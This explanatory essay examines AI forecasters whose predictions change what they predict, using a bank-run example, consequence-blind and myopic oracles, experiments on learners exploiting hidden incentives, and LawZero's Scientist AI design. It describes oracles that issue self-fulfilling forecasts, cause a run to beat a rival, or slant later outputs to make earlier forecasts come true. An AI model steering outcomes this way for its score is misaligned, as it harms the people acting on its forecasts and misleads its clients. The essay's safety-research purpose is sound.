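Copies of one AI might have good reason to trust each other. If they always give the same answer, they always score zero. A copy that treats its rival's answer as fixed still does best by being honest, but one that treats its own answer as evidence of its rival's expects to score zero whatever it reports. The score then gives it no reason to tell the truth. Causal and evidential reasoning agreed about Emily's bribe, but they differ here, and the client needs the AI to reason causally.

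A forecaster may also have a private interest in the decision. Chen and colleagues leave such interests out of their model, but *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that keep experts truthful even when they care which action the client takes. Hudson's scheme alone imposes only a limited penalty for lying. An expert can get the manager to pick B over A by claiming that B has a 51% chance, at a relative penalty of 0.25, so lying is worthwhile if the private benefit exceeds that. A client who knows roughly how large the benefit is can make the penalty large enough to outweigh it, but she is unlikely to know this about an AI whose aims she doesn't understand.

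### When nobody can list the responses

Conditional forecasts remove the forecaster's influence only over choices that the list of responses spells out. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can't affect how good a given dish is, but predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead her to order something cheap. Listing every dish would solve this but make the list much longer.

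Hudson shows that a client can search a million options in about 20 comparisons. The client splits the list in half, asks forecasters what would happen if she continued the search in each half, discards the half that looks worse, and repeats. She needs only one comparison if she first asks a forecaster to predict which option she will end up choosing, then compares that option with all the others taken together. Both methods assume that someone can describe every option and that the forecasters can work out how the rest of the search would go.

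The approach suits hospitals and governments, where one decision maker picks from a list of responses, but it works poorly for a bank run, where thousands of depositors each decide for themselves. An AI could correctly report that the bank will fail if 40% of depositors withdraw their money. Depositors already suspect this and want to know how many will withdraw.

### When the forecast has another way to act

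Suppose a regulator asks for the chance of a bank run with and without a deposit guarantee, and the newspaper prints both figures. The forecast can affect the outcome through the regulator's decision, but also through depositors who read the newspaper. If there is no guarantee and depositors react to the figure printed for that case according to f, the forecast for that case again has three correct values.

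Competition can make matters worse. Suppose two AIs forecast the risk of a run without a guarantee, and the newspaper prints the first AI's figure but keeps the second AI's figure secret until the question resolves. If both report 0.1, both score zero. If the first AI instead reports that a run is certain, the chance of one rises to 94.6%. Its penalty is 0.054 and its rival's is 0.767, so it gains 0.71 by causing a run that its rival didn't predict. Without a rival, it would have gained only 0.036 from the same switch.

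The newspaper can prevent this by letting the rival see the printed figure before it answers. The rival then reports f(p), and the first AI's relative penalty is (p − f(p))², which is zero only at the three fixed points. The printed forecast will be correct, but the AI has no reason to choose the fixed point that keeps the bank open.

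## A predictor trained on past records and then made public

Developers often train forecasters on questions whose answers they already know, as the researchers who trained GPT-OSS-120b on resolved news events did. Nothing the model predicts during training can change what happened. Once the developer releases the model and people start reading its forecasts, the forecasts have effects for the first time. Rubi and Johannes argue that this training doesn't determine what the model will do after its release.

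### Policies that fit the same records

If the evidence supports a probability of q for some past event, the best report under the Brier penalty is q. Several policies, or rules for turning questions into answers, would lead a model to report q. Their answers differ only after the model is released. The table shows this for the newspaper's bank, which has a 0.30 chance of a run if nobody reads a forecast.

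| Policy | Report on a past event | Report on the bank run |
|---|---|---|
| Predict as if nobody will read the answer | q | 0.30 |
| Report the probability it believes, given that people will read it | q | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 |
| Maximise the expected score of this answer | q | 1 |
| Maximise the expected score of all its answers | q | depends on what people would ask next |

Rubi and Johannes compare the second and third policies using an event with two correct public forecasts. If the oracle reports an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B, those become the true chances. The same happens if it reports 30% for A and 70% for B. An oracle that maximises its expected score picks the first forecast, because its expected Brier penalty is lower (0.16 rather than 0.21). An oracle that truthfully reports its estimates could give either forecast, so the choice depends on something else, such as which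 one its calculation reaches first.

This example considers only correct forecasts. An unrestricted score maximiser would usually do better still with a slightly false one.

Past records also can't show whether an oracle aims for accuracy in foresight or in hindsight. Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run on Monday, and on Tuesday the editor asks it to write an article about the bank. If its aim is for Monday's forecast to turn out right, it has a reason to write something alarming, but if its aim was only to make the best forecast it could on Monday, it has no reason to slant the article. The two kinds of oracle behave identically in training because they never get to act after forecasting.

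### Ignoring consequences and describing another world

Rubi and Johannes introduced the terms "consequence-blind" and "consequence-aware" for oracles. A consequence-blind oracle ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They distinguish this from being counterfactual, which depends on the world the answer describes. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight describes a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends. A counterfactual oracle could also describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose the description to affect the people who do read it. Rubi and Johannes conclude that predicting a counterfactual world makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it also makes the oracle consequence-blind.

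The reverse combination is an oracle that predicts the real world but doesn't identify itself in it. Its model of the world may include a newspaper that prints a certain AI system's forecasts and depositors who react to them, but not the fact that the oracle is that system. To predict a bank run, it has to predict the system's forecast, which in turn depends on the system's prediction of its own forecast, and so on.

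Suppose the oracle guesses what the system will print, works out how likely a run would be if that guess were printed, and uses the result as its next guess. If it repeats this, its guesses follow the same path as retraining, from 0.5 to 0.1 or from 0.7 to 0.9, but in a single calculation before the newspaper prints anything.

A blind oracle can therefore output a self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9. Rubi and Johannes find this worrying, but they think a blind oracle could be safer than a consequence-aware one because it may not be choosing the fixed point to serve a goal. The calculation may also never settle, as with the government that has a known threshold for distancing.

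An oracle with no information that people would see its predictions would more reliably disregard their effects, but it would be hard to build. Developers would have to find and remove the model's information about itself, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer its own situation. Rubi and Johannes suggest that even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough for the model to infer it.

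### Lonely causal decision theory

Rubi and Johannes say that a consequence-blind oracle is equivalent to one following a "lonely" causal decision theory. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposed this theory to prevent AI systems from deceiving people. An ordinary causal decision maker considers everything its choice would bring about. A lonely one ignores any influence its choice has on other agents' decisions or its own future ones. It assumes that those decisions respond to a fixed guess about what it will choose, rather than to the choice itself.

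The causal half of the theory makes the oracle ignore acausal connections, where its choice is evidence about something that it doesn't cause. The lonely half makes it ignore effects that pass through other people's decisions. Rubi and Johannes assume that a forecast can affect events only through those decisions.

Suppose the newspaper's AI follows this theory, and its fixed guess about what it will print gives even odds to 0.1 and 0.9. It averages the chances of a run that would follow from those two forecasts and prints the result, 0.5. The true chance then becomes 0.476. If the guess gave 90% probability to 0.1 and 10% to 0.9, the AI would print 0.18, and the true chance would be about 0.14. The AI isn't steering depositors in either case, but its forecast is slightly wrong, by an amount that depends on a guess someone has to specify.

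The theory also depends on the AI recognising which parts of the world are agents. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* warns that its guarantees disappear if the AI models a person as a mechanism in which no single part is an agent. This could easily happen with a bank run, because an economist would naturally model thousands of depositors as a single flow of money that rises or falls with the forecast. An AI using that model would identify no agents whose decisions it had to avoid influencing, so it could forecast that a run was certain in order to cause one.

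If a person graded the forecasts, a lonely AI would have no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one, because it believes that its answer can't affect the grader's decision. The newspaper would therefore need an automatic system that compares the forecast with the outcome, and the AI would have to see that system as a mechanism and the depositors as agents.

### Caring about one answer at a time

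A more modest aim is myopia, where the oracle optimizes only the accuracy of its current answer. An oracle that optimizes accuracy across all its answers, like the counterfactual oracle with longer-term aims, has an incentive to influence which questions people ask. Whether it should seek or avoid extra questions can depend on whether it minimizes total penalty or maximizes total reward, even though this choice doesn't affect its best answer to any single question. Suppose the oracle can get people to ask an extra question about an event with a 10% chance. The question would add an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so an oracle that minimizes its total penalty should avoid it. If each answer instead earns a reward of 1 minus its penalty, the question would add an expected 0.91, so an oracle that maximizes its total reward should seek it out.

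A myopic oracle has neither reason, but it can still influence the event it forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think this may be less dangerous than it sounds, because people won't usually go along with a forecast that says their own actions will hurt them. They note exceptions where an action makes sense for each person once everyone expects the bad outcome, such as selling shares before a market fall. A bank run is another exception.

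Myopia can also fail if the oracle treats its answers as correlated. Suppose it has 100 open questions, and distorting any one answer adds 0.01 to that answer's expected penalty but lowers the expected penalty on each of the other 99 by 0.001. A myopic oracle that takes its other answers as given won't distort this one. But if it reasons that distorting this answer means it will probably distort the others too, those 99 distortions would lower this answer's expected penalty by 0.099, for a net gain of 0.089. It therefore distorts the answer, even though it is optimizing only this answer's score. Evidential reasoning had a similar effect on Emily when the children decided at breakfast.

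Training on past records can't rule this out either, because the recorded outcomes are the same whatever the oracle answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that a clever acausal oracle would behave exactly like a causal one on the training data.

It is also harder to get good long-range forecasts from a myopic model, which optimizes only for results people can check soon. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes asking such a model to predict its own next forecast, rewarding it when that forecast arrives, and using the real outcome only for the last step. With monthly forecasts for a year, the last is scored against the event and each of the others against the one that follows. A model that takes its later answers as given should try to predict them honestly, but one that treats them as correlated with its current one could answer 50% every month and predict itself perfectly in every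 month but the last.

### Is honest reporting the simplest policy?

Rubi and Johannes give one reason for optimism. An oracle that maximises its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out which report would score best. On past records, the second step is unnecessary because the best report is always the estimate itself. If training tends to find simpler policies, it should therefore favour those that report truthfully.

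This argument has some force for a small model trained only to forecast, but it is weaker for a general-purpose model, which may already have learned to search for high-scoring answers in other tasks. Using that ability for forecasting might add very little complexity. According to Hudson, one way steering could arise is through a model that searches over possible predictions, whether by design or because it learned to.

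The comparison also changes after release. Truthful reporting takes only one step if an event has the same probability whatever the oracle reports. But if the report affects the event, the oracle has to find a forecast that will still be true once people have read it, which is an extra calculation the model never practised on past records. By the same standard, the simplest policy might be to ignore the release and report 0.30 for the bank run, which would avoid steering but make the forecast wrong. The simplicity argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that the model will become a score maximiser, but it doesn't show which other policy the model will follow.

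Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle blind to both its causal and its acausal influence is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. They are more hopeful about myopia. When a commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic, one of the two replied that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes training towards myopia and there was no way to guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter had begun to develop tests for myopia in language models, using a definition that not everyone accepts.

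A developer could add practice cases to the training data in which a simulated audience reacts to the forecast. Hudson's experiments with competing forecasters show that this kind of training can reduce manipulation in small networks. But a model might learn to be honest only in cases that resemble the practice ones.

### Learners that found a hidden incentive

The best-known early experiments on this problem tested the learning process instead of a finished model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they will face. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, and revealed if the learner would act on it after enough training.

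In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. This false prediction raises the expected squared error in the current round by at least 0.25 but makes the next round easier. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used this strategy.

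Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring rule was the same, but the learners now often made the false prediction, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 faced easier rounds afterwards, so it was more likely to be kept and copied.

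A second test showed that setting a learner to ignore future rewards doesn't always stop it from acting in ways that increase them. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in that round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should always defect. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and set it to ignore all future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

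This happened because the learner usually repeated its last action. Most of its cooperation came right after earlier cooperation, when rewards were higher, so cooperating looked better than it was. The learner had no decision theory, but it behaved much like the oracle that treats its answers as correlated. Something similar happened with population-based training, even with replacement after every round.

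Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping partly solves the problem. It moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both tests. But with ten learners and replacement after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping didn't work well in a larger simulation, where a system learned to predict which news articles users would click. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

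These experiments support the earlier warning that keeping whichever model has the best live score can reward steering, even if the training does not. They provide less evidence about a single model trained only on past records, because the learners were exposed to the effects of their own predictions throughout training.

### Telling a model what its answer is for

A more recent experiment tested whether language models change an answer when they are told its purpose. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls by S&P 500 companies and asked it to rate each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second version of the prompt added one sentence saying the score would later help predict the company's monthly stock return.

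Cao and colleagues then calculated the return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest scores and selling the fifth with the lowest. They compared returns in the months before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

| Average monthly return | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Model told the purpose | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Model not told | 1.069% | 2.239% |

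Before the cutoff, telling the model the purpose added 0.483 percentage points a month, but afterwards it added almost nothing. If the extra sentence had made the model read the transcripts more carefully, the advantage should have continued. Cao and colleagues conclude that the sentence led the model to draw on what it had already learned about later events. They found the same pattern when the model rated competition and the scores were used to predict earnings, and with stock returns when they used Gemini 2.5.

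For example, GPT-5 rated First Republic Bank −0.55 for April 2023 when given the purpose, and its written reasoning mentioned the bank's failure on 1 May. When it wasn't given the purpose, it relied on the transcript and gave 0.3.

Withholding the purpose was difficult. In a further test, Cao and colleagues replaced the extra sentence with a short exchange before the task about whether sentiment scores predict stock returns. In a regression measuring how much the altered scores add to the prediction of returns, the coefficient was 0.709 with this hint and 0.682 with the explicit sentence. Telling the model to audit its own reasoning for hindsight reduced the coefficient to 0.373 but didn't remove the effect.

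Cao and colleagues call the model that isn't told the purpose of its score "goal-blind", which is different from consequence-blind. The stock returns had already happened, so neither version of the model could affect them. A model told what its score is for may also reasonably take this as a request for a better prediction. The study does cast doubt on one way of making an oracle consequence-blind, which is to avoid telling it that people will use its answers. If a passing remark can reveal the purpose of a score, a newspaper would struggle to hide from its AI that depositors read the forecasts.

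### Language models whose forecasts set the price

Other experiments do let forecasts change outcomes. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated a laboratory experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, with copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in their place. The forecasts largely determine the price. If m is their average, the price is

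(20/21)(m + 3) + noise

in a market where higher forecasts raise the price, and

(20/21)(123 − m) + noise

in one where they lower it. Both have a fixed point at 60. The instructions told the models which kind of market they were in and that accurate forecasts would earn them more. Prices approached 60 slowly in the first kind of market. In the second they oscillated and settled quickly. People had shown the same broad difference, though the models varied less from one another.

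The models could therefore handle forecasts that affect what they predict, but in this market they have no incentive to influence the price to improve their scores. A forecaster's expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the expected price, plus the variance of the noise, which is 0.25 whatever the forecast. Unlike in the bank-run example, no forecast makes the outcome easier to predict, so an honest forecaster and a score maximiser would behave the same way.

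A blind forecaster is also hard to identify in the market, because one forecast in six has so little influence. Suppose higher forecasts raise the price and the other five forecasts average 50. A forecaster who knows the formula and allows for its own influence would forecast 50.57. One who ignores its influence and assumes that all six forecasts average 50 would forecast 50.48. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would hide this difference of 0.09.

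Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a similar experiment with 15 language models. Here the current price depends on the forecasts for the next period, as it might in a stock market:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05.

If everyone expects a steady price of 60, that forecast fulfils itself, and so does a forecast of a bubble in which the gap above 60 grows by 5% each period. With some models the price settled near 60, while others produced bubbles like those of human participants. When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models in one market, the same set-up led to a stable price in some runs and repeated bubbles in others. Advanced models that forecast 60 when grouped with similar models began to follow trends when the other forecasters did. This earned them more but could make prices more volatile.

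A forecaster who predicted the others well would also follow a trend, so following one isn't evidence of steering. But this market does contain a small incentive to use a new forecast to make the previous one more accurate, because each new forecast moves the price that determines the previous one's payment. Suppose a model's last forecast is going to be two points too high. Raising its new forecast would lift the current price slightly but make the new forecast less accurate. If the next price stays the same, the model's total squared error is lowest when it raises the new forecast by about 0.3 points. If six copies treat their answers as correlated, the best increase is about 1.0 points each. The models don't know the formula or how many others are forecasting, so they would have trouble finding either adjustment.

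The incentive is easier to see in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), where language models trade an asset and forecast its price. They earn 5 units of cash for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. If a model has forecast 14 and the price is heading for 18, it could sell some of its holdings to push the price back toward 14. Comparing its trades with those of a model with no forecast to be scored would help show whether it trades to make its earlier forecast accurate.

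An experimenter could test for blindness more directly by using the bank-run function with simulated depositors who react to each forecast. The experimenter would train a model on banks whose forecasts nobody read, then add the depositors' response rule to its input and publish its forecasts. A forecast near 0.30 would suggest that the model ignores its readers' reactions, one near 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would suggest honest reporting, and one near 1 would suggest score maximisation. But a model that detected the experiment might give different forecasts when real depositors were reading.

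## LawZero's Scientist AI and training that ignores consequences

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing the Scientist AI, a proposed system meant to stay honest after its release. Training on past records alone doesn't guarantee this. The Scientist AI's training includes questions about the effects of its own answers but never rewards it for those effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced the proposal in 2025. Bengio and colleagues set out the most detailed version in a paper that LawZero released in July 2026.

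LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. The Scientist AI is supposed to be able to work out that such a prediction would come true, but have no reason to make it.

### A fixed dataset and a single target

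The central component, the predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training data go through a step called contextualization, which separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something. If a newspaper printed that a bank was failing, the record includes only the fact that the newspaper printed this on a certain date. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the bank was failing. This is meant to make the predictor explain what people write, including their attempts to persuade, instead of imitating it.

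Let D be this dataset, which stays fixed throughout training, and let P₀ be the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior favours causal models with short descriptions. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on the data:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

Training adjusts the predictor Q to minimise an objective J(Q), which is zero if Q agrees with P on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates P. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is misleading.

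The main rule is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This applies to choosing between saved versions of a model as well as to each training step. For example, keeping whichever model scored best on its published forecasts would break the rule, even if all the candidates had been trained only on old records.

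Events that happen after release may enter a larger dataset for a later training run. This resembles the retraining that took the newspaper's forecasts to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the starting point, except that the new records include what the newspaper printed as well as what the depositors did. A month of bank runs after forecasts of 0.9 should therefore teach the predictor what happens when the newspaper prints 0.9, not that runs are common whatever it prints.

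### "What if the newspaper printed 0.9?"

Because Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an intervention, the predictor learns to answer questions of the form

Q(run | do(print q)),

which is the chance of a bank run if the newspaper prints q. The word "do" means that someone sets the printed number, as opposed to observing it and drawing conclusions about why it was printed. An accurate predictor's answers reproduce the response function f. It can also say what would happen if the newspaper printed nothing, and its answer of 0.30 is then the same as that of an oracle scored only on unread answers.

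Since each question already specifies the printed number, the answer can't change the chance that it describes. McCarthy's assumption that the forecaster can't influence the event therefore holds for each question, although it fails for the forecast that the newspaper eventually prints. Together, the answers form a conditional forecast whose conditions are, unusually, the numbers that the newspaper could print. These are easy to list, whereas nobody could list all the ways that thousands of depositors might respond. The hard part is predicting how depositors would react to each number.

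Code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(print q)).

This is the fixed-point condition, with the predictor's estimates in place of the true response function. Before the newspaper printed anything, the scaffold could query the predictor on every percentage from 0 to 100, and it would find that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 satisfy the condition.

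The same procedure would produce honest answers in the garden of imps. The only consistent answers are a probability of 1 for the child in front of Emily and 0.5 for each of the others. A system in Emily's position could correctly predict that denying the visible child would bring the other ten outside, but that prediction wouldn't lead it to deny the child.

### Choosing which forecast to release

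If several forecasts would come true, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them using explicit criteria that people have audited. One permitted criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a harmful event that the designers have specified. If that event is a bank run, the scaffold releases 0.1, and the chance of a run falls from 30% to 10%. The system as a whole has then steered the depositors, but for a reason that people can read in the code and change.

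The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the harm from releasing an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would cause harm, so the system returns "no prediction".

The guardrail measures the risk of harm in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount α, compared with releasing nothing. For the bank, where the chance of a run is 30% if the newspaper prints nothing, the changes in log-odds are as follows.

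| Forecast released | Chance of a run | Change in log-odds compared with silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | −1.35 |
| 0.6 | 60% | +1.25 |
| 0.9 | 90% | +3.04 |

With α set to 1, the guardrail would withhold 0.6 and 0.9 even if the scaffold had no rule for choosing between correct forecasts.

This depends on silence being the cautious option. Suppose depositors learn that the newspaper withholds alarming forecasts. Silence might then raise the chance of a run to 50%. Printing 0.6 would add only 0.41 to the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

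When no forecast would come true, the scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. In the distancing example, where the government acts if the forecast exceeds 0.5, the gap is smallest at exactly 0.5. The government then does nothing and the outbreak is certain. A forecast of 0.51 has a very slightly larger gap but prevents the outbreak. The guardrail doesn't help, because an outbreak is just as certain if the government gets no forecast. The scaffold's criteria therefore need to include whether the outbreak happens as well as the size of the gap.

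In *The Scientist AI*, a March overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to choosing between correct forecasts. They suggest that the choice can ignore consequences, for example by picking the answer that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this further. If it means the forecast closest to 0.5, the newspaper would print 0.6. An honest expert with a Brier penalty would avoid that forecast, so the rule removes the preference for predictable worlds. But printing 0.6 also doubles the chance of a run compared with printing nothing.

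The July paper's approach seems better. Accuracy can't decide between forecasts that would all be accurate, so the choice needs another criterion, and even one that ignores consequences still affects what happens. The drawback is that designers must say which outcomes are worse. They faced the same difficulty when adding a penalty for bank runs to the Brier penalty, but the AI still misreported the risk in that case. Under the July paper's approach, the designers' preferences only select among forecasts that should already be correct.

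Keeping the choice outside the predictor also prevents a lie that could otherwise lower its penalty. Suppose developers trained the predictor on the Brier penalty of the forecasts that the newspaper printed. Honest answers to the "what if" questions would lead to a printed forecast of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.09. If the predictor instead claimed that 1 was the only consistent forecast, and the guardrail did not block that answer, its penalty would be 0.054. The ban removes the incentive to lie because nobody scores the predictor on what happens after release.

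### Consequence-invariance as a symmetry

Bengio and colleagues also give the ban a mathematical form. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow. Every possible world where it lands heads has a counterpart with the same past where it lands tails, and the prior gives the two the same probability. Swapping heads and tails in all these worlds is an example of a reshuffle, written σ. An allowed reshuffle rearranges possible futures without changing the past or the prior probability of any event.

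A predictor is consequence-invariant if every allowed reshuffle leaves its answers unchanged:

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

Here σy is the statement y becomes after the reshuffle. The predictor σQ answers each question the way Q answers the reshuffled question. An objective is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q). A training process is consequence-invariant if a step from σQ to σQ′ is always as likely as a step from Q to Q′.

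The posterior has this property, and the proof is short:

P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

= P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D)

= P(y | x).

The second line follows because a reshuffle leaves D alone, since D is part of the past, and doesn't change prior probabilities.

An objective that rewards particular outcomes does not have this invariance. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying the first makes heads more likely and deploying the second makes tails more likely, and the objective scores the first higher because it rewards heads. Swapping heads and tails turns each predictor into the other. An invariant objective would give each predictor the same score before and after the swap, so it would have to score the two equally, which contradicts the first's higher score.

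Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process and its objective not favour one reshuffled version of a predictor over another. They don't require the predictor itself to be invariant during training, because a randomly initialised network makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail that condition.

### A random walk that forecasts can push

The paper's main illustration is a number z that moves one step to the left or right in each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, with forecasts below 1/4 counted as 1/4 and those above 3/4 counted as 3/4. Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, as in Bob's leap, so a predictor can choose any of them to steer z without losing accuracy. A predictor with the goal of bringing z to 10 could publish 3/4 whenever z was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Its forecasts would always be correct,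 and z would move towards 10 by half a step per round on average.

Now consider the reshuffle that mirrors the number line. It swaps left and right, turns z into −z and turns each published forecast q into 1 − q. It is an allowed reshuffle if the prior treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

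The push to the right at z is b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), which implies b(0) = 0. Any push towards 10 at z therefore requires an equal push towards −10 at −z. The predictor that steers towards 10 breaks the condition because it pushes right by 1/4 at both z = 5 and z = −5.

The first limitation is that the condition allows steering towards a target that the mirror leaves in place, such as z = 0. For example, publishing 1/4 whenever z is positive and 3/4 whenever it is negative satisfies b(−z) = −b(z) and keeps z close to 0.

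This limitation matters for the problem scoring rules create. In Bob's leap, the expected Brier penalty is the same for credences of x and 1 − x. A reward based on this penalty favours certainty but treats success and failure equally, so mirror symmetry alone doesn't rule it out. The explicit ban does, because it forbids rewarding a predictor for the outcomes of its published forecasts. The formal condition therefore doesn't obviously replace the ban. Bengio and colleagues argue that the condition excludes the standard kind of violation, where training favours one outcome over another, but they leave its exact relationship to the ban for future work.

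The second limitation is that the protection depends on how many allowed reshuffles move the target somewhere else that the predictor can be asked about. For example, if the walk instead moves z around a clock face from a random starting hour, reshuffles can also rotate the clock. An invariant predictor then has to publish the same forecast at every hour, so it can't steer z toward three o'clock. With rotations alone, it could still publish 3/4 everywhere and drive z clockwise. If the mirror applies too, the only forecast left is 1/2.

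Real events may have far fewer symmetries. If the newspaper prints 0.2, the chance of a run is 0.158. If the two cases were mirror images, the chance after a forecast of 0.8 would be 0.842, but it is 0.821. Once this is known from past records, simply swapping runs with quiet days is no longer an allowed reshuffle. Bengio and colleagues call the number of symmetries a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

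### The safety bound

Even without a reward for steering, training might produce a predictor that steers by accident. The central theorem limits the probability of this. Fix a harmful event H, and call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount A, compared with never releasing anything. Then, at every step of training,

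probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network is randomly initialised. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it can't be higher than C × R.

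If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by up to 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing. How much assurance the theorem gives therefore depends on how strong the argument is that both numbers are small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to approve about 100 dangerous replies to each, which makes 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio argued in a talk on the same idea, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that predictors with goals of their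 own take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

The case for a small C is that training uses no information about which predictors are dangerous. It could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as gradient size. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing predictors with similar losses and checking whether such quantities predict which ones are dangerous.

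The argument for a tiny R is much weaker if the mistakes aren't independent, although Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Neural networks apply what they learn in one conversation to others. If one predictor in a hundred underestimates the danger of flattery, it might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and R would be about one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues accept in the appendix that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot without affecting its loss.

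R would also be very hard to measure, because the bands that matter most have low loss and a randomly initialised network would almost never land in one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

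The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk below A if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. This assumption is needed because even a perfect predictor could contribute to harm if many individually acceptable answers added up. For example, 30 answers that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.1 could together raise its probability from 5% to about 50%. For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that needs only this assumption and accuracy. As training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, its risk approaches that of the posterior. This result doesn't cover predictors released before training has brought them close enough.

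The bound applies to goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude from it mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and data chosen to cause harm. They also exclude agents built on top of the predictor and cases where several predictors interact. The last exclusion matters for forecasts because, if two newspapers used separate systems, each system would need to predict what the other newspaper would print.

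### What is still missing

No complete training algorithm exists yet. The paper specifies contextualization only through requirements, and it states what the objective must achieve without giving one that is ready to use. It does sketch one way to satisfy the ban. Training would split the objective into a part that explains the past and a part that predicts the future, with a stop-gradient between them:

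J = J_past(beliefs about the past) + J_future(predictions, with those beliefs held fixed).

Errors in predicting the future then can't change the predictor's explanation of the past. Bengio and colleagues haven't established whether this also meets the formal condition. They plan to start from a randomly initialised network because an existing language model may already have absorbed human goals. They still think experiments on existing models could provide useful evidence.

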